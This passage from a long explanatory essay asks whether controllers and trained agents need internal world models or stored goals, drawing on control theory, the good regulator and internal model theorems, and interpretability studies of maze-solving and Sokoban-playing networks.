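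McBeath and colleagues doubted that fielders use this method, because people are also bad at judging acceleration. They proposed that a fielder runs so that the ball's image moves in a straight line against the background. If β is the sideways angle between the ball and home plate, where the batter stands, the fielder keeps tan α / tan β constant, which again doesn't require knowing the distance. If the image starts to curve towards the ground, the ball will drop in front of the fielder, and if it curves upwards, the ball will pass over her. People are very good at seeing whether a line curves. The rule would also explain why fielders find balls hit straight at them harder to catch, since those balls have no sideways motion to use.

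The two rules predict different running paths. A fielder who cancels the acceleration should run straight at constant speed, whereas one who keeps the image straight should run along a curve, speeding up and then slowing down. McBeath and colleagues filmed two students from a tower as they caught balls launched from about 50 metres away. In the 28 catches they analysed, 71% of the paths curved and 75% varied in speed as the straight-image rule predicted. Only 3% showed the constant speed that the acceleration rule predicted.

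The pattern is strong, but it comes from two people, and other researchers read the evidence differently. *The optic trajectory is not a lot of use* argues that fielders in a later study by the same group were following the acceleration cue. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) described the problem as unresolved and set out to test both rules against a third possibility, that fielders predict the landing point from a mental model of the ball's flight. Prediction would have an advantage if the fielder lost sight of the ball.

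If either rule is right, the fielder can reach the landing place by keeping a feature of the image constant, without any internal state that specifies where the ball will land. The Los Angeles Times' *Outfielders Use Eyes, Not Head* (1995) reported the researchers' suggestion that this is why fielders so often run into walls. A fielder who follows the rule gets no warning that the ball will come down beyond the fence. The collisions are only weak evidence that fielders use such a rule, though, because a fielder who had calculated the landing point could also forget about the wall.

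### Powers and the control of perception

William Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology, built a general theory of behaviour on loops like these. According to his perceptual control theory, which he set out in a 1973 book, organisms control their perceptions rather than their outputs. A driver keeping her car in its lane turns the steering wheel as far as she must to keep the view through the windscreen as she wants it, rather than aiming for a particular angle of the wheel. If a crosswind picks up, she changes the angle to keep the view the same. If she decides to change lanes, she turns the wheel although nothing in her view has changed, because she now wants to see something different.

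Powers opposed the behaviourist idea that a stimulus enters the organism and triggers a response. Richard Kennaway, who has simulated walking robots on Powers's principles, illustrates the objection with a computer task in which someone uses a mouse to keep a moving mark lined up with a fixed one. The position of the moving mark is the mouse position plus a slowly drifting disturbance that the person cannot see. Because good control keeps that sum close to zero, the mouse position must be roughly the negative of the disturbance. Kennaway reports a typical correlation of about −0.99 between the mouse position and the disturbance, but almost no correlation between the mouse position and the position of the mark the person is watching.

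The room shows the same pattern. Over a winter of slowly changing weather, the room temperature that the integral controller measures would barely change, while its heating would follow the outdoor temperature, which it doesn't measure. Someone who looked only for correlations between its temperature readings and its heating might conclude that the controller didn't use its sensor.

Powers arranged his loops in a hierarchy, in which a higher loop changes the reference values of lower ones. When someone bends her wrist, one loop sets new reference values for muscle tension and lower loops adjust the muscles until they match, so she doesn't need to calculate a command for each muscle. Powers proposed about nine levels, from the intensity of single signals up to principles and whole systems of ideas. The lower levels fit fairly well with what physiologists know about movement, but the upper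 levels are much more speculative. The reference values at the top can't come from a higher loop, so something else, such as heredity or early experience, has to set them.

Perceptual control theory therefore includes stored goals, because every loop in Powers's hierarchy has a reference value. In the theory, these values refer to perceptions rather than to states of the world. If organisms do control perceptions, they will act wrongly when their perceptions are inaccurate, as the thermostat did when the candle distorted its reading.

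The theory also describes what happens when two loops control the same quantity with different reference values. Suppose a room has a powerful heater set to 22 degrees and an equally powerful air conditioner set to 18. At 20 degrees, both run at full power and cancel each other out, so any draught or patch of sunlight can change the temperature. Each machine eases off only when the room gets close to its own setting, and the other then pushes the temperature back. An observer would see weak control around some temperature between 18 and 22, although neither machine is set to a temperature in that range. Powers thought that people with conflicting aims behave similarly. In his example, someone who wants both to be agreeable and to stand up for himself drifts between the two until circumstances push him close to one extreme.

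### Does a controller need a model?

Kennaway uses the thermostat to argue that a system can control something without containing a model of it, contrary to a common assumption. He defines a model as a set of internal signals that relate to each other in the same way as the corresponding things outside. A weather simulation contains a model in this sense, since its numbers for pressure and wind affect each other roughly as real pressure and wind do. A simple proportional thermostat only multiplies an error by a constant. It doesn't represent the walls, sense the sunshine that warms the room, or predict what its heating will do. The engineer who designed it needed a model of the room but didn't have to build that model into the device.

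One of Kennaway's simulated robots has six legs and 44 proportional controllers. It walks over uneven ground, stays upright in a wind it can't sense, and finds food by comparing the strength of a smell at its two antennae. It has no information about the terrain ahead, though people who watch it go around a hill to reach food tend to think it planned the route. The robot uses the lengths of its own limbs to work out where its feet are, so it contains a model of its body but not of its surroundings.

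Kennaway claims only that control by itself doesn't require a model, and a single working thermostat is enough to show this if his definition is right. He accepts that some controllers contain models and that models can be useful.

His critics replied that he hadn't clearly defined "model". One wrote that even a rock is a model of the universe under a loose enough interpretation. Another proposed a precise test based on information theory, in which a controller models its environment if knowing the controller's state lets someone describe the environment in a shorter message. A thermostat passes this test easily, because its sensor reading gives the room temperature.

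Kennaway answered that this changes the meaning of the word. A thermometer's reading also tracks the room temperature, but a thermometer controls nothing, so the tracking can't explain how a thermostat works. The rule that turns the heating up when the room is cold explains it. He seems right, but the integral controller is a harder case than the one he discusses. Its running total settles at I = 2 − 0.1T_out, so anyone who knows the equation can read the outdoor temperature from it. It is still a very poor model of the weather, because it records how much heating the room needs, whatever the reason. If the insulation fails, I rises just as it would in a cold spell, and nothing in the controller distinguishes the two causes.

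Another objection is that the thermostat's design reflects facts about the room even if no signal represents them. The most important of these, as the reversed heat pump shows, is that turning up the heating must make the room warmer. One critic called this a very simple model. Kennaway replied that once the device exists, how it works depends only on what is in it, not on the reasoning behind its design.

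Both sides agree on how a thermostat works and what happens if someone reverses its wiring. The definition of "model" matters mainly when people draw general conclusions from it, as in some theorems about when a successful controller must contain a model. Kennaway's examples are also compatible with stored goals, since his thermostat explicitly stores its reference value. For trained networks, the examples are a reason not to infer a world model from behaviour that looks planned. But the critics are right that a trained network depends on facts about its training environment and may fail when those facts change.

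### How much of the brain works this way?

Kennaway goes further and suggests that everything a brain does consists of control systems. That doesn't follow from the thermostat example, which shows only that simple loops can do one kind of job. Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces motivation, disputes a similar claim made in a series of blog posts, which present feedback as a unified theory of psychology. He thinks feedback is important in the brain, but that its advocates overstate how much it explains and how closely the brain's loops resemble those in engineers' diagrams.

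Byrnes's main example is hunger. A group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, becomes more active in response to a hormone from an empty stomach and less active in response to hormones from a full gut and from body fat. These neurons affect how strongly a person wants to eat, how well they tolerate pain, and how much energy the body uses to keep warm. Byrnes agrees that this is feedback, but when he asks whether it has a reference value and a part that compares that value with a measurement, he answers "kinda, but not really per se". He points to literature that uses the term "settling points" instead of set points. The room with fixed heating has a settling point, since it returns to 20 degrees after a disturbance although no part of it has 20 degrees as a target.

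This weakens the claim that every feedback loop has a separate reference value more than it weakens the idea that feedback keeps behaviour on target. The heater that follows u = 18 − 0.9T has no separate reference value either, yet it still regulates temperature by feedback.

Byrnes has a stronger example against the idea that errors drive everything. People sometimes avoid drinking water because they won't be able to find a toilet later. Their bladder is comfortable at that moment, so a loop that monitored it would have no error to correct. To explain this with a feedback loop, a defender of Powers would have to add a model to it. Some higher loop could control an imagined future perception, but imagining how one will feel in two hours is a prediction that requires knowing what drinking does. Byrnes himself thinks the brain predicts the consequences of plans and compares how good they seem.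 Bodily feedback affects that comparison, for instance by making food seem more attractive to a hungry person.

He also warns that the theory can become empty. Saying that eating corrects a shortage of food is informative, but saying that a joke gives pleasure because it corrects a shortage of laughter only restates that people enjoy laughing. And angry people often look for more reasons to be angry, which is the opposite of what a loop that reduced anger would do.

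Byrnes sees no reason to expect a single theory of the brain, just as nobody needs one principle that covers both the shoulder's ball-and-socket joint and the kidney's filtering of blood. His own account is open to dispute, and he says he wrote the piece quickly. But even if the details of that account are wrong, the water example still shows that people can act on a need before any sensor registers it.

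### Guidance from outside

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, argue that an agent's guidance comes from outside the agent. They identify two signs of goal-directed behaviour, persistence (returning to a course after being pushed off it) and plasticity (reaching a goal from many starting points). In their view, both are possible because the agent is inside a larger physical structure, a field, that directs it wherever it goes. A sea turtle can find the beach where it hatched because the Earth's magnetic field surrounds it throughout the journey. The turtle's brain and muscles are essential, they say, but could not direct it there without the field.

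For example, a dung beetle that has collected a ball of dung needs to leave the pile in a straight line, before other beetles steal it. In experiments, beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight lines, while those fitted with small shields that blocked their view of the sky became disoriented. Babcock and McShea conclude that studying only the beetle's nervous system would leave out the structure that guides the beetle.

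They apply the word "field" very broadly. Caribou move towards places with fewer mosquitoes, so a mosquito population large enough to surround a herd counts as a field. Even a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl counts as goal-directed, though only minimally. They accept this breadth because they think goal-directedness comes in degrees.

The theory is right that run-time feedback needs something to observe. A robot that steers towards a lamp can't find its charger in the dark, however well its wiring works. But Babcock and McShea also claim that the magnetic field is the turtle's only source of information about the path to its beach, and this seems too strong. Two turtles that hatched on different beaches can swim through the same stretch of ocean, in the same magnetic field, and head for different places, so something in the turtles must account for the difference. Likewise, a beetle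 can't work out from the Milky Way alone which direction leads away from the dung pile, because the pile could be on any side of the beetle.

Goals that are absent or imaginary create a greater difficulty. In the sixteenth century, several expeditions searched South America for El Dorado, a city of gold that did not exist. The explorers were persistent and set out from different places, but a nonexistent city could not produce a physical field to guide them. Babcock and McShea count wants and intentions as fields. They require only that a field be external to the thing it guides, and that thing may be one part of an organism. So they could say that an explorer's intention was a field that guided his movements from elsewhere in his body. But such an intention is a stored goal, since changing it would send the explorer somewhere else.

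## Does reliable control require an internal model or a stored goal?

Kennaway's thermostat holds a room near a set temperature without representing the room. Several theorems seem to show that a successful controller must contain a model of whatever it controls. They conflict with the thermostat example less than they appear to, because "model" means different things in different theorems and the theorems apply to different kinds of controller. None of them shows that a controller must store its goal, since each one either takes the goal as given or doesn't involve one.

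### The good regulator theorem

The most quoted result comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A system is in some state S, a regulator responds with R, and together they determine an outcome, Z = ψ(R, S). When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, S covers the bird's flight and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), measures how spread out the outcomes are and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

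Suppose mild and cold days are equally common, and a heater has a low and a high setting. The low setting on a mild day and the high setting on a cold day both bring the room to 20 degrees. The high setting on a mild day brings it to 25, and the low setting on a cold day leaves it at 15. If a regulator always picks "high" on cold days but tosses a coin on mild ones, the room is at 20 degrees three-quarters of the time and 25 degrees otherwise, so the entropy of the room's temperature is 0.81 bits. If the regulator always picks "low" on mild days instead, the entropy falls to zero.

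The proof generalises this example. If a regulator's random choices lead to two different outcomes in the same state of the system, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall lowers the entropy of the outcomes. So a regulator that minimises this entropy must produce just one outcome in each state. It might still choose at random between two responses that have the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator has exactly one response to each state, R = h(S). They call such a regulator a model of the system because h maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

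This is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose the heater is in a deep cellar where the weather has no effect and the low setting always gives 20 degrees. A heater stuck on "low" is then an optimal regulator, and it counts as a model of the weather because "always low" is also a mapping from weather to settings. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes this objection. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that a regulator that just copied the system's state would also count as a model, however complicated the system was. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, so it never has to reconstruct anything from partial information. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators, the unnecessarily complex ones, are not models.

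The theorem's criterion of success, low entropy, doesn't specify a target either. *A Straightforward Explanation* points out that a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit would have very low entropy. A regulator can therefore be "good" in this sense without pursuing a goal anyone wanted, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a stored goal inside it.

Conant and Ashby also called control by error primitive, because the controller can't react until something has gone wrong. A thermostat works this way. A cow's brain increases heat production when its blood cools, but usually the skin senses cold air and the body responds before the blood temperature falls. Conant and Ashby concentrated on regulators that, like the cow's skin, sense the cause of a disturbance, though they thought the theorem covered both kinds.

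Wentworth proposed conditions under which a regulator really would have to build a model. Imagine a robot that tours a building in the morning and learns in the afternoon which delivery to make. Its memory is limited, so it must decide what to keep before it knows the task. Wentworth assumes that:

- the regulator makes the best possible decisions, measured by expected utility
- information arrives in at least two stages, so the regulator must carry some of it forward
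- the regulator stores as little as it can without making worse decisions
- the later information can select from a rich enough set of tasks that any difference in what the regulator should believe about the system would matter for at least one of them.

If what the robot learns on two mornings should lead it to different beliefs about the building, some afternoon task would require different actions, so its memory must differ too. If it should reach the same beliefs on both mornings, storing different memories would waste space. The stored information therefore corresponds exactly to the probabilities that the robot should assign to the possible states of the building, which makes it a model in the ordinary sense. The argument doesn't apply to a thermostat, which has the same task every day and can act on its current reading. The robot also forms its model before it is given a goal from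 outside.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a separate result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham (1976) presented in *The internal model principle of control theory*. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, says informally that a good controller incorporates a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to track. The formal versions hold in more specialised settings. *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* deals with linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up. In these systems, a controller that removes the error completely, and still does so after small changes in the system's parameters, must use feedback from the quantity it regulates. The feedback loop must also contain a model of the dynamic structure of the outside signals, both references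 and disturbances.

"Model" here means a generator, a component that can produce the signal without outside help. Engineers describe the possible signals by a small set of equations called an exosystem. KTH's *Output Regulation and Internal Model Principle*, a set of lecture notes from the Swedish university, gives two examples. The equation dw/dt = 0 generates every constant signal, with the starting value determining which constant. The pair

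dw₁/dt = ωw₂, dw₂/dt = −ωw₁

generates every smooth wave of frequency ω. The wave can have any height and timing, but its frequency is fixed.

The heated room shows why exact control needs a generator. When the room is at exactly 20 degrees, the error is zero whether the weather calls for 2 degrees of heating an hour or 3, so the controller has to keep producing the right amount with no error to respond to. A proportional controller can't do this, but the integral term can. At 20 degrees, its equation, dI/dt = 0.2(20 − T), becomes dI/dt = 0, which generates constants, so the term can stay at 3, or at any other value, for as long as the weather stays the same.

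The integrator can generate only constants, so it cancels other disturbances less well. If the temperature outside falls steadily by one degree an hour, the heating has to keep rising, but the integral term rises only while the room is too cold, so the room settles half a degree below its target. If the outdoor temperature swings 5 degrees either side of its average every 24 hours, the room still swings by almost half a degree each way. An engineer could remove this swing by adding an oscillator with a 24-hour period to the loop. The oscillator would cancel daily swings of any size, but would not fully cancel a 20-hour cycle.

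Even with a generator, the loop must be stable for the error to disappear. In an example from Purdue University course notes, the reference rises steadily and a single integrator leaves a permanent error of 2. Replacing it with two integrators in a row supplies the missing generator, but the error then swings back and forth by larger and larger amounts.

The principle also allows exceptions. A controller needs no generator if a small error is acceptable, as with the proportional thermostat. The generator may also be part of the controlled system instead of the controller. According to *Tracking and Regulation*, a controller needs an integrator to track a constant target unless the system it controls already contains one. A cart on a level track contains one, because its position is the running total of its velocity. A rule that drives the cart towards a mark at a speed proportional to its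 distance from the mark will bring it exactly there if nothing else pushes it.

So the internal model principle and Kennaway's argument are compatible. The principle requires a model of the outside signals, which may be as simple as dw/dt = 0, but not a representation of the walls or the weather. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) notes that this simplest model needs no calibration, which helps explain why integral control has been so successful. For more complicated signals, it considers requiring an exact internal copy of the signal generator unrealistic in practice.

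In this theory, the reference value is an outside signal, just as the weather is. The same integrator would work equally well for a target of 17 degrees. The principle requires the controller to be able to produce constants, but it does not specify where the number 20 is stored, or whether any part of the machine stores it.

### Models that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents, such as Braitenberg's vehicles, that perform tasks with no apparent model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as something an observer attributes to an agent, which reconciles these agents with the idea that every good regulator has a model.

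An observer first chooses a "good set", the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of combinations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that occur with it in that group and treats the list as the agent's belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs defined this way always change consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every possibility that the old belief and the new evidence leave open.

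A thermostat can illustrate the construction. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. After each change, the thermostat switches the heater on if the room is below 20 and off otherwise. If the room starts at 18 or 19 with the heater on, or at 20 or 21 with it off, it will stay between 18 and 21. An observer who counts that range as success can treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 18 or 19, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. After a minute of heating, a room at 18 or 19 must be at 19 or 20. If the sensor then reads "below 20", the room must be at 19. The heater stays on, which still means "18 or 19", so under this interpretation the thermostat has forgotten the exact temperature, but its belief is true. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting.

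The same construction works for a doorstop, which has only one state. Its attributed belief, that the door is in one of the good states, never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and don't recommend taking it seriously. A detective is at the other extreme, with attributed beliefs that would change with each clue to reflect what the detective had learned. Many simple agents fall in between.

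This explains how a theorem about all regulators can be true without implying that simple agents have hidden complexity. But the theorem applies even to a doorstop, so an engineer can't use it to decide which of two mechanisms a machine contains. It also covers only deterministic agents and environments that change in discrete steps. The observer supplies the goal by choosing the good set, so two biologists who chose different good sets could attribute different goals and beliefs to the same animal. Virgo and colleagues regard neither attribution as a property of the animal alone.

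### World models in agents that can pursue many goals

The strongest result about trained agents comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), which examines what an agent must know about its environment to pursue many different goals. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "model" than Conant and Ashby's mapping, because someone with these probabilities can simulate the environment.

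The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a history of states and a goal ψ and returns an action. Goals can be sequences of sub-goals, or choices between sequences. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to repair a machine step by step or else find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal up to depth n it must satisfy a regret bound:

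P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy achieves ψ).

If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The environment must have finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed transition probabilities. The basic theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't choose actions at random.

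Richens and colleagues prove their result with a procedure that recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 when pushed, and a researcher wants to infer that number from the choices of a robot that always acts optimally. She tells the robot to press either a green or a red button and then push the door on ten visits. The robot succeeds if it pressed green and the door opens at most r times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than r times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome.

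| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Button the robot presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

The robot switches to green at r = 7, so the researcher estimates the probability as 7/10. More visits would give a finer estimate but require a deeper goal. An imperfect robot might switch a little early or late, but the regret bound limits the resulting error in her estimate.

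The general guarantee is that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.8, goals of depth 101 determine the probability to within 0.06, and goals of depth 10,001 to within 0.006. The relative error can be much larger for rare events. At depth 101, the error bound for an event with a probability of one in a thousand is nearly five times the probability itself, so a capable agent may contain almost no information about how likely the event is.

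For agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals, however, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy places no useful limit on the transition probabilities. For example, a robot that has to open a door on the next step will push if pushing is more likely to work than pulling, whether pushing works 30% or 90% of the time.

Their experiment suggests that the procedure can also work outside the theorem's conditions. They trained agents on recordings of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. The environment was tiny, so the result does not show that the procedure would be practical for a large modern agent.

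*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions. One extension covers agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons every time would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door. The paper also showed that much simpler goals are enough, such as "the door opens r times in a row, or it stays shut s times in a row".

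The other extension covers agents that can't fully observe their environment, but its goals still refer to the true states. The robot must make the door open seven times even if it can't see the door. The best policy for such a goal is to choose the right button and then wander at random, and the robot may succeed without being able to tell. The result wouldn't hold if the goals referred only to what the robot observes, because in a world where every state looks the same, an agent could do perfectly on such goals without knowing how the world works.

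Richens and colleagues conclude that no training method can produce a general agent without a world model. This follows from their definition of a world model, which requires only that someone could work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy. An enormous table listing the best action for every history and goal would therefore qualify. They acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not whether the agent uses one to plan. Finding out whether real networks represent plans requires experiments on their activations.

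The theorem also provides no evidence about stored goals, because it covers agents that receive their goal as an input. The researcher gives the robot a goal with each question and watches which button it presses. If an agent has only ever pursued one goal and can't accept another, the researcher can't ask it these questions. The video-game agent that ran to the end of each level and a thermostat with a fixed setting are both examples. The theorem gives no reason to expect such agents to have world models, though it doesn't show that they lack them.

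An agent that can pursue new goals also can't necessarily cope with a changed environment. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent needs a causal model to adapt to a wide enough range of changes. An agent might know that a door's light and its lock always change together without knowing whether one controls the other. That knowledge could be enough for every goal in the original building, but not after someone rewires the light.

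### One rule, many possible goals

Even when someone knows exactly how an agent behaves, the behaviour may fit several mechanisms. Consider the cart on its level track again. Let x be its distance from the mark and u its velocity, so dx/dt = u. A designer wants the cart to reach the mark without wasting effort, and chooses u to minimise

∫(qx² + ru²)dt,

where q is the penalty for distance and r is the penalty for effort, both positive. Let k = √(q/r), so that q = rk². Then

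qx² + ru² = r(u + kx)² − 2rkxu.

Since u = dx/dt, the last term is the rate of change of −rkx². If the cart starts at x₀ and ends at the mark, that term adds rkx₀² to the total cost however the cart gets there. The designer can reduce only the squared term, which is zero if u = −kx throughout. So the best policy is

u = −√(q/r)·x.

Suppose someone wires a sensor to the motor so that u = −2x. The machine contains no penalties and compares no alternatives, but it acts exactly like an optimiser with q/r = 4. A second machine could store q = 4 and r = 1 and calculate the same rule, and a third could search at every moment for the movement with the lowest penalty. On the level track, all three would follow the same path. An observer who was sure that the machine was an optimiser could still learn only the ratio of its penalties, because q = 8 and r = 2 would produce the same behaviour.

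In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked for which costs, if any, a given control rule is the best one. This general version of the puzzle is now known as the inverse problem of optimal control. The answer depends on the surroundings as well as the rule. Suppose the cart is on top of a hill and rolls away faster the further it gets from the mark, so dx/dt = x + u. Among rules of the form u = −kx that bring the cart to the mark, the best one now satisfies k² − 2k = q/r. An optimiser with q/r = 4 that took account of the hill would increase k from 2 to about 3.24. The wired machine would keep k at 2 and still reach the mark, but its cost would be about 24% higher by the optimiser's standard.

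An observer who saw the wired machine only on the hill would calculate q/r = 2² − 2 × 2 = 0. She would conclude that its designer penalised effort but not distance, as long as the cart reached the mark in the end. On the level track she would infer a different goal, although the wiring is the same. Some rules fit no goal of this kind. On the hill, u = −1.5x also brings the cart to the mark, but q/r would have to be −0.75, which means rewarding distance from the mark.

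Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same kind of inference to trained agents, estimating a reward function from a policy and a known environment. Richens and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the reward can be fully determined only from the best policy in several environments. In the cart example, no single ratio of penalties fits the wired machine's behaviour both on level ground and on the hill, so observing it in both places rules out an optimiser that has fixed penalties and takes account of the hill. But a machine with two wired rules, k = 2 for level ground and k = 3.24 for the hill, would match that optimiser in both places. To tell these two machines apart without testing them on a third kind of ground, an engineer would have to open them, look for a stored value of q, and check whether changing it changes how the cart moves.

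## What has been found inside trained game-playing agents?

Researchers have looked for stored targets inside networks trained to play games, where the rules are simple enough for an observer to tell what the agent should be doing. The most detailed studies cover a maze game in which the agent must find cheese, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and chess.

These studies can reveal that a network stores a location, such as where the cheese is. They can also reveal a plan, meaning internal states that encode what the agent will do later and influence whether it does so, or a standard for judging one place or plan better than another. A delivery robot could store an address and a route without any standard if an office computer had chosen both.

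### A network that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 3.5 million weights, receives a small image of a maze at every step, and moves one square at a time. In training, a piece of cheese always lay somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares, and reaching it earned ten points and ended the run.

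When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. In a few mazes it reached neither. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner fork at some square, the agent reached the cheese about 71% of the time. The researchers could predict where it would go 82% of the time using just three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close to the fork in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the path to it.

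About halfway through, the network holds 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, called channels. The researchers found eleven in which high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they ran it on one maze but replaced the eleven grids with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels also carry a little information about something else.

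They then changed one number out of 32,768, raising a value in channel 55 to 5.5. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well in larger mazes and for places further from the usual path to the top-right corner. Sometimes the agent ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

To measure how well the edit worked, the researchers averaged the probability of the correct move along the direct path to each target square. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. At 0.647 per move, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, although it could still reach the target by a detour.

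Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as redundant, distributed and retargetable. They are redundant because eleven channels all carry the cheese's location. They are distributed because other parts of the network must also track it, since moving the real cheese redirected the agent better than editing all eleven channels did. They are retargetable because changing them sometimes sends the agent somewhere else.

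The channels pass two of the four tests for a stored goal, since they contain the cheese's location and the network uses it. It is less clear that they act as a target, because the network works out the location again from each new image. If someone moved the cheese during a run, the channels should follow it, which makes them more like a thermostat's sensor reading than its dial. A later part of the network turns that reading into movement towards the cheese, but the researchers did not isolate that part.

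Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers recorded how the network's activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that change while the agent was running. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese, and often behaved as if it were not there. But adding the change a second time did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese. If the change had measured how strongly the network favoured cheese, one would expect doubling it to have some effect.

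The network only partly passes the last test, which is whether the agent can use its skills to reach a new target. It can walk to many places where it would not otherwise have gone, but it reaches them less reliably the further they are from its usual route.

### Does the maze network have a reward function inside it?

Turner, who supervised the maze study, thinks the network does not represent a reward function and optimise it. Part of his argument is that many reward functions fit the training mazes, including one that rewards the agent for reaching the bottom-left square in any maze unlike those in training. If training had picked one of these at random, the agent would probably have gone to neither the cheese nor the top-right corner. Before he saw how the agent behaved in new mazes, Turner predicted that it would tend to go to the top-right region and search harder for cheese once there.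 He reasoned that training builds motivations tied to whatever obviously accompanied reward.

The training setup also makes it hard to name a single goal that the network learned. An agent that only aimed for the top-right region would not have earned full reward even in training, because the cheese could be in any of as many as 25 squares there. An agent that always went to the cheese would have earned full reward, but the trained agent doesn't always do that in new mazes.

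This is a good reason not to assume that training selects one reward function at random from those that fit, but a weaker reason to think that no reward function describes the agent. As one of Turner's critics pointed out, an agent can act as if it were maximising something that it doesn't store, like the wired cart on its level track. Turner and his colleagues themselves suggested a reward function that might describe the agent. It would give the agent a little at each step for being near the corner and a fixed amount for being on the cheese's square, with later gains counting for less. They doubt that this would predict the agent's behaviour well, but think it deserves a fair test.

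As for what the network stores, Turner says only that what they found inside it is in some tension with a represented reward function.

### Plans for pushing boxes

In Sokoban, an agent has to push four boxes onto four marked squares in an 8×8 room. It can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into an unmarked corner is stuck and the level can't be solved. The networks in the main studies share a design called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A DRC network has three layers of memory, each with 32 channels laid out as grids over the board. At every step it receives the current board, runs through its three layers three times, and chooses a move. Its designers did not give it a separate model of the game, so any planning it does must have developed in training.

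Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the network's memory to predict the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto each square, and the direction, if any, in which it would next push a box off that square. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. When drawn on the board, the predicted directions usually formed routes from the boxes to the targets.

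The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that saves work by building a path from both ends until the halves meet. In some levels the network first marked out an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate during the wait.

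To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the agent's memory to mark the short route as "never" and to point the agent towards the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The agent chose a route for itself in half of the levels and for a box in the other half.

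| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Same, with random edits | Box goes the long route | Same, with random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits made with the trained probes did much better on average than random edits, whose results varied widely. When the researchers used the trained probes to edit a few squares, the rest of the plan also changed, and the probes showed a new route through squares they had not edited.

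These were handmade levels, chosen to have two available routes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. Editing the memory to change a box's direction worked in 49% of cases. This rose to 82% when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for any alternative direction, excluding directions that would obviously trap the box. Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7% of cases.

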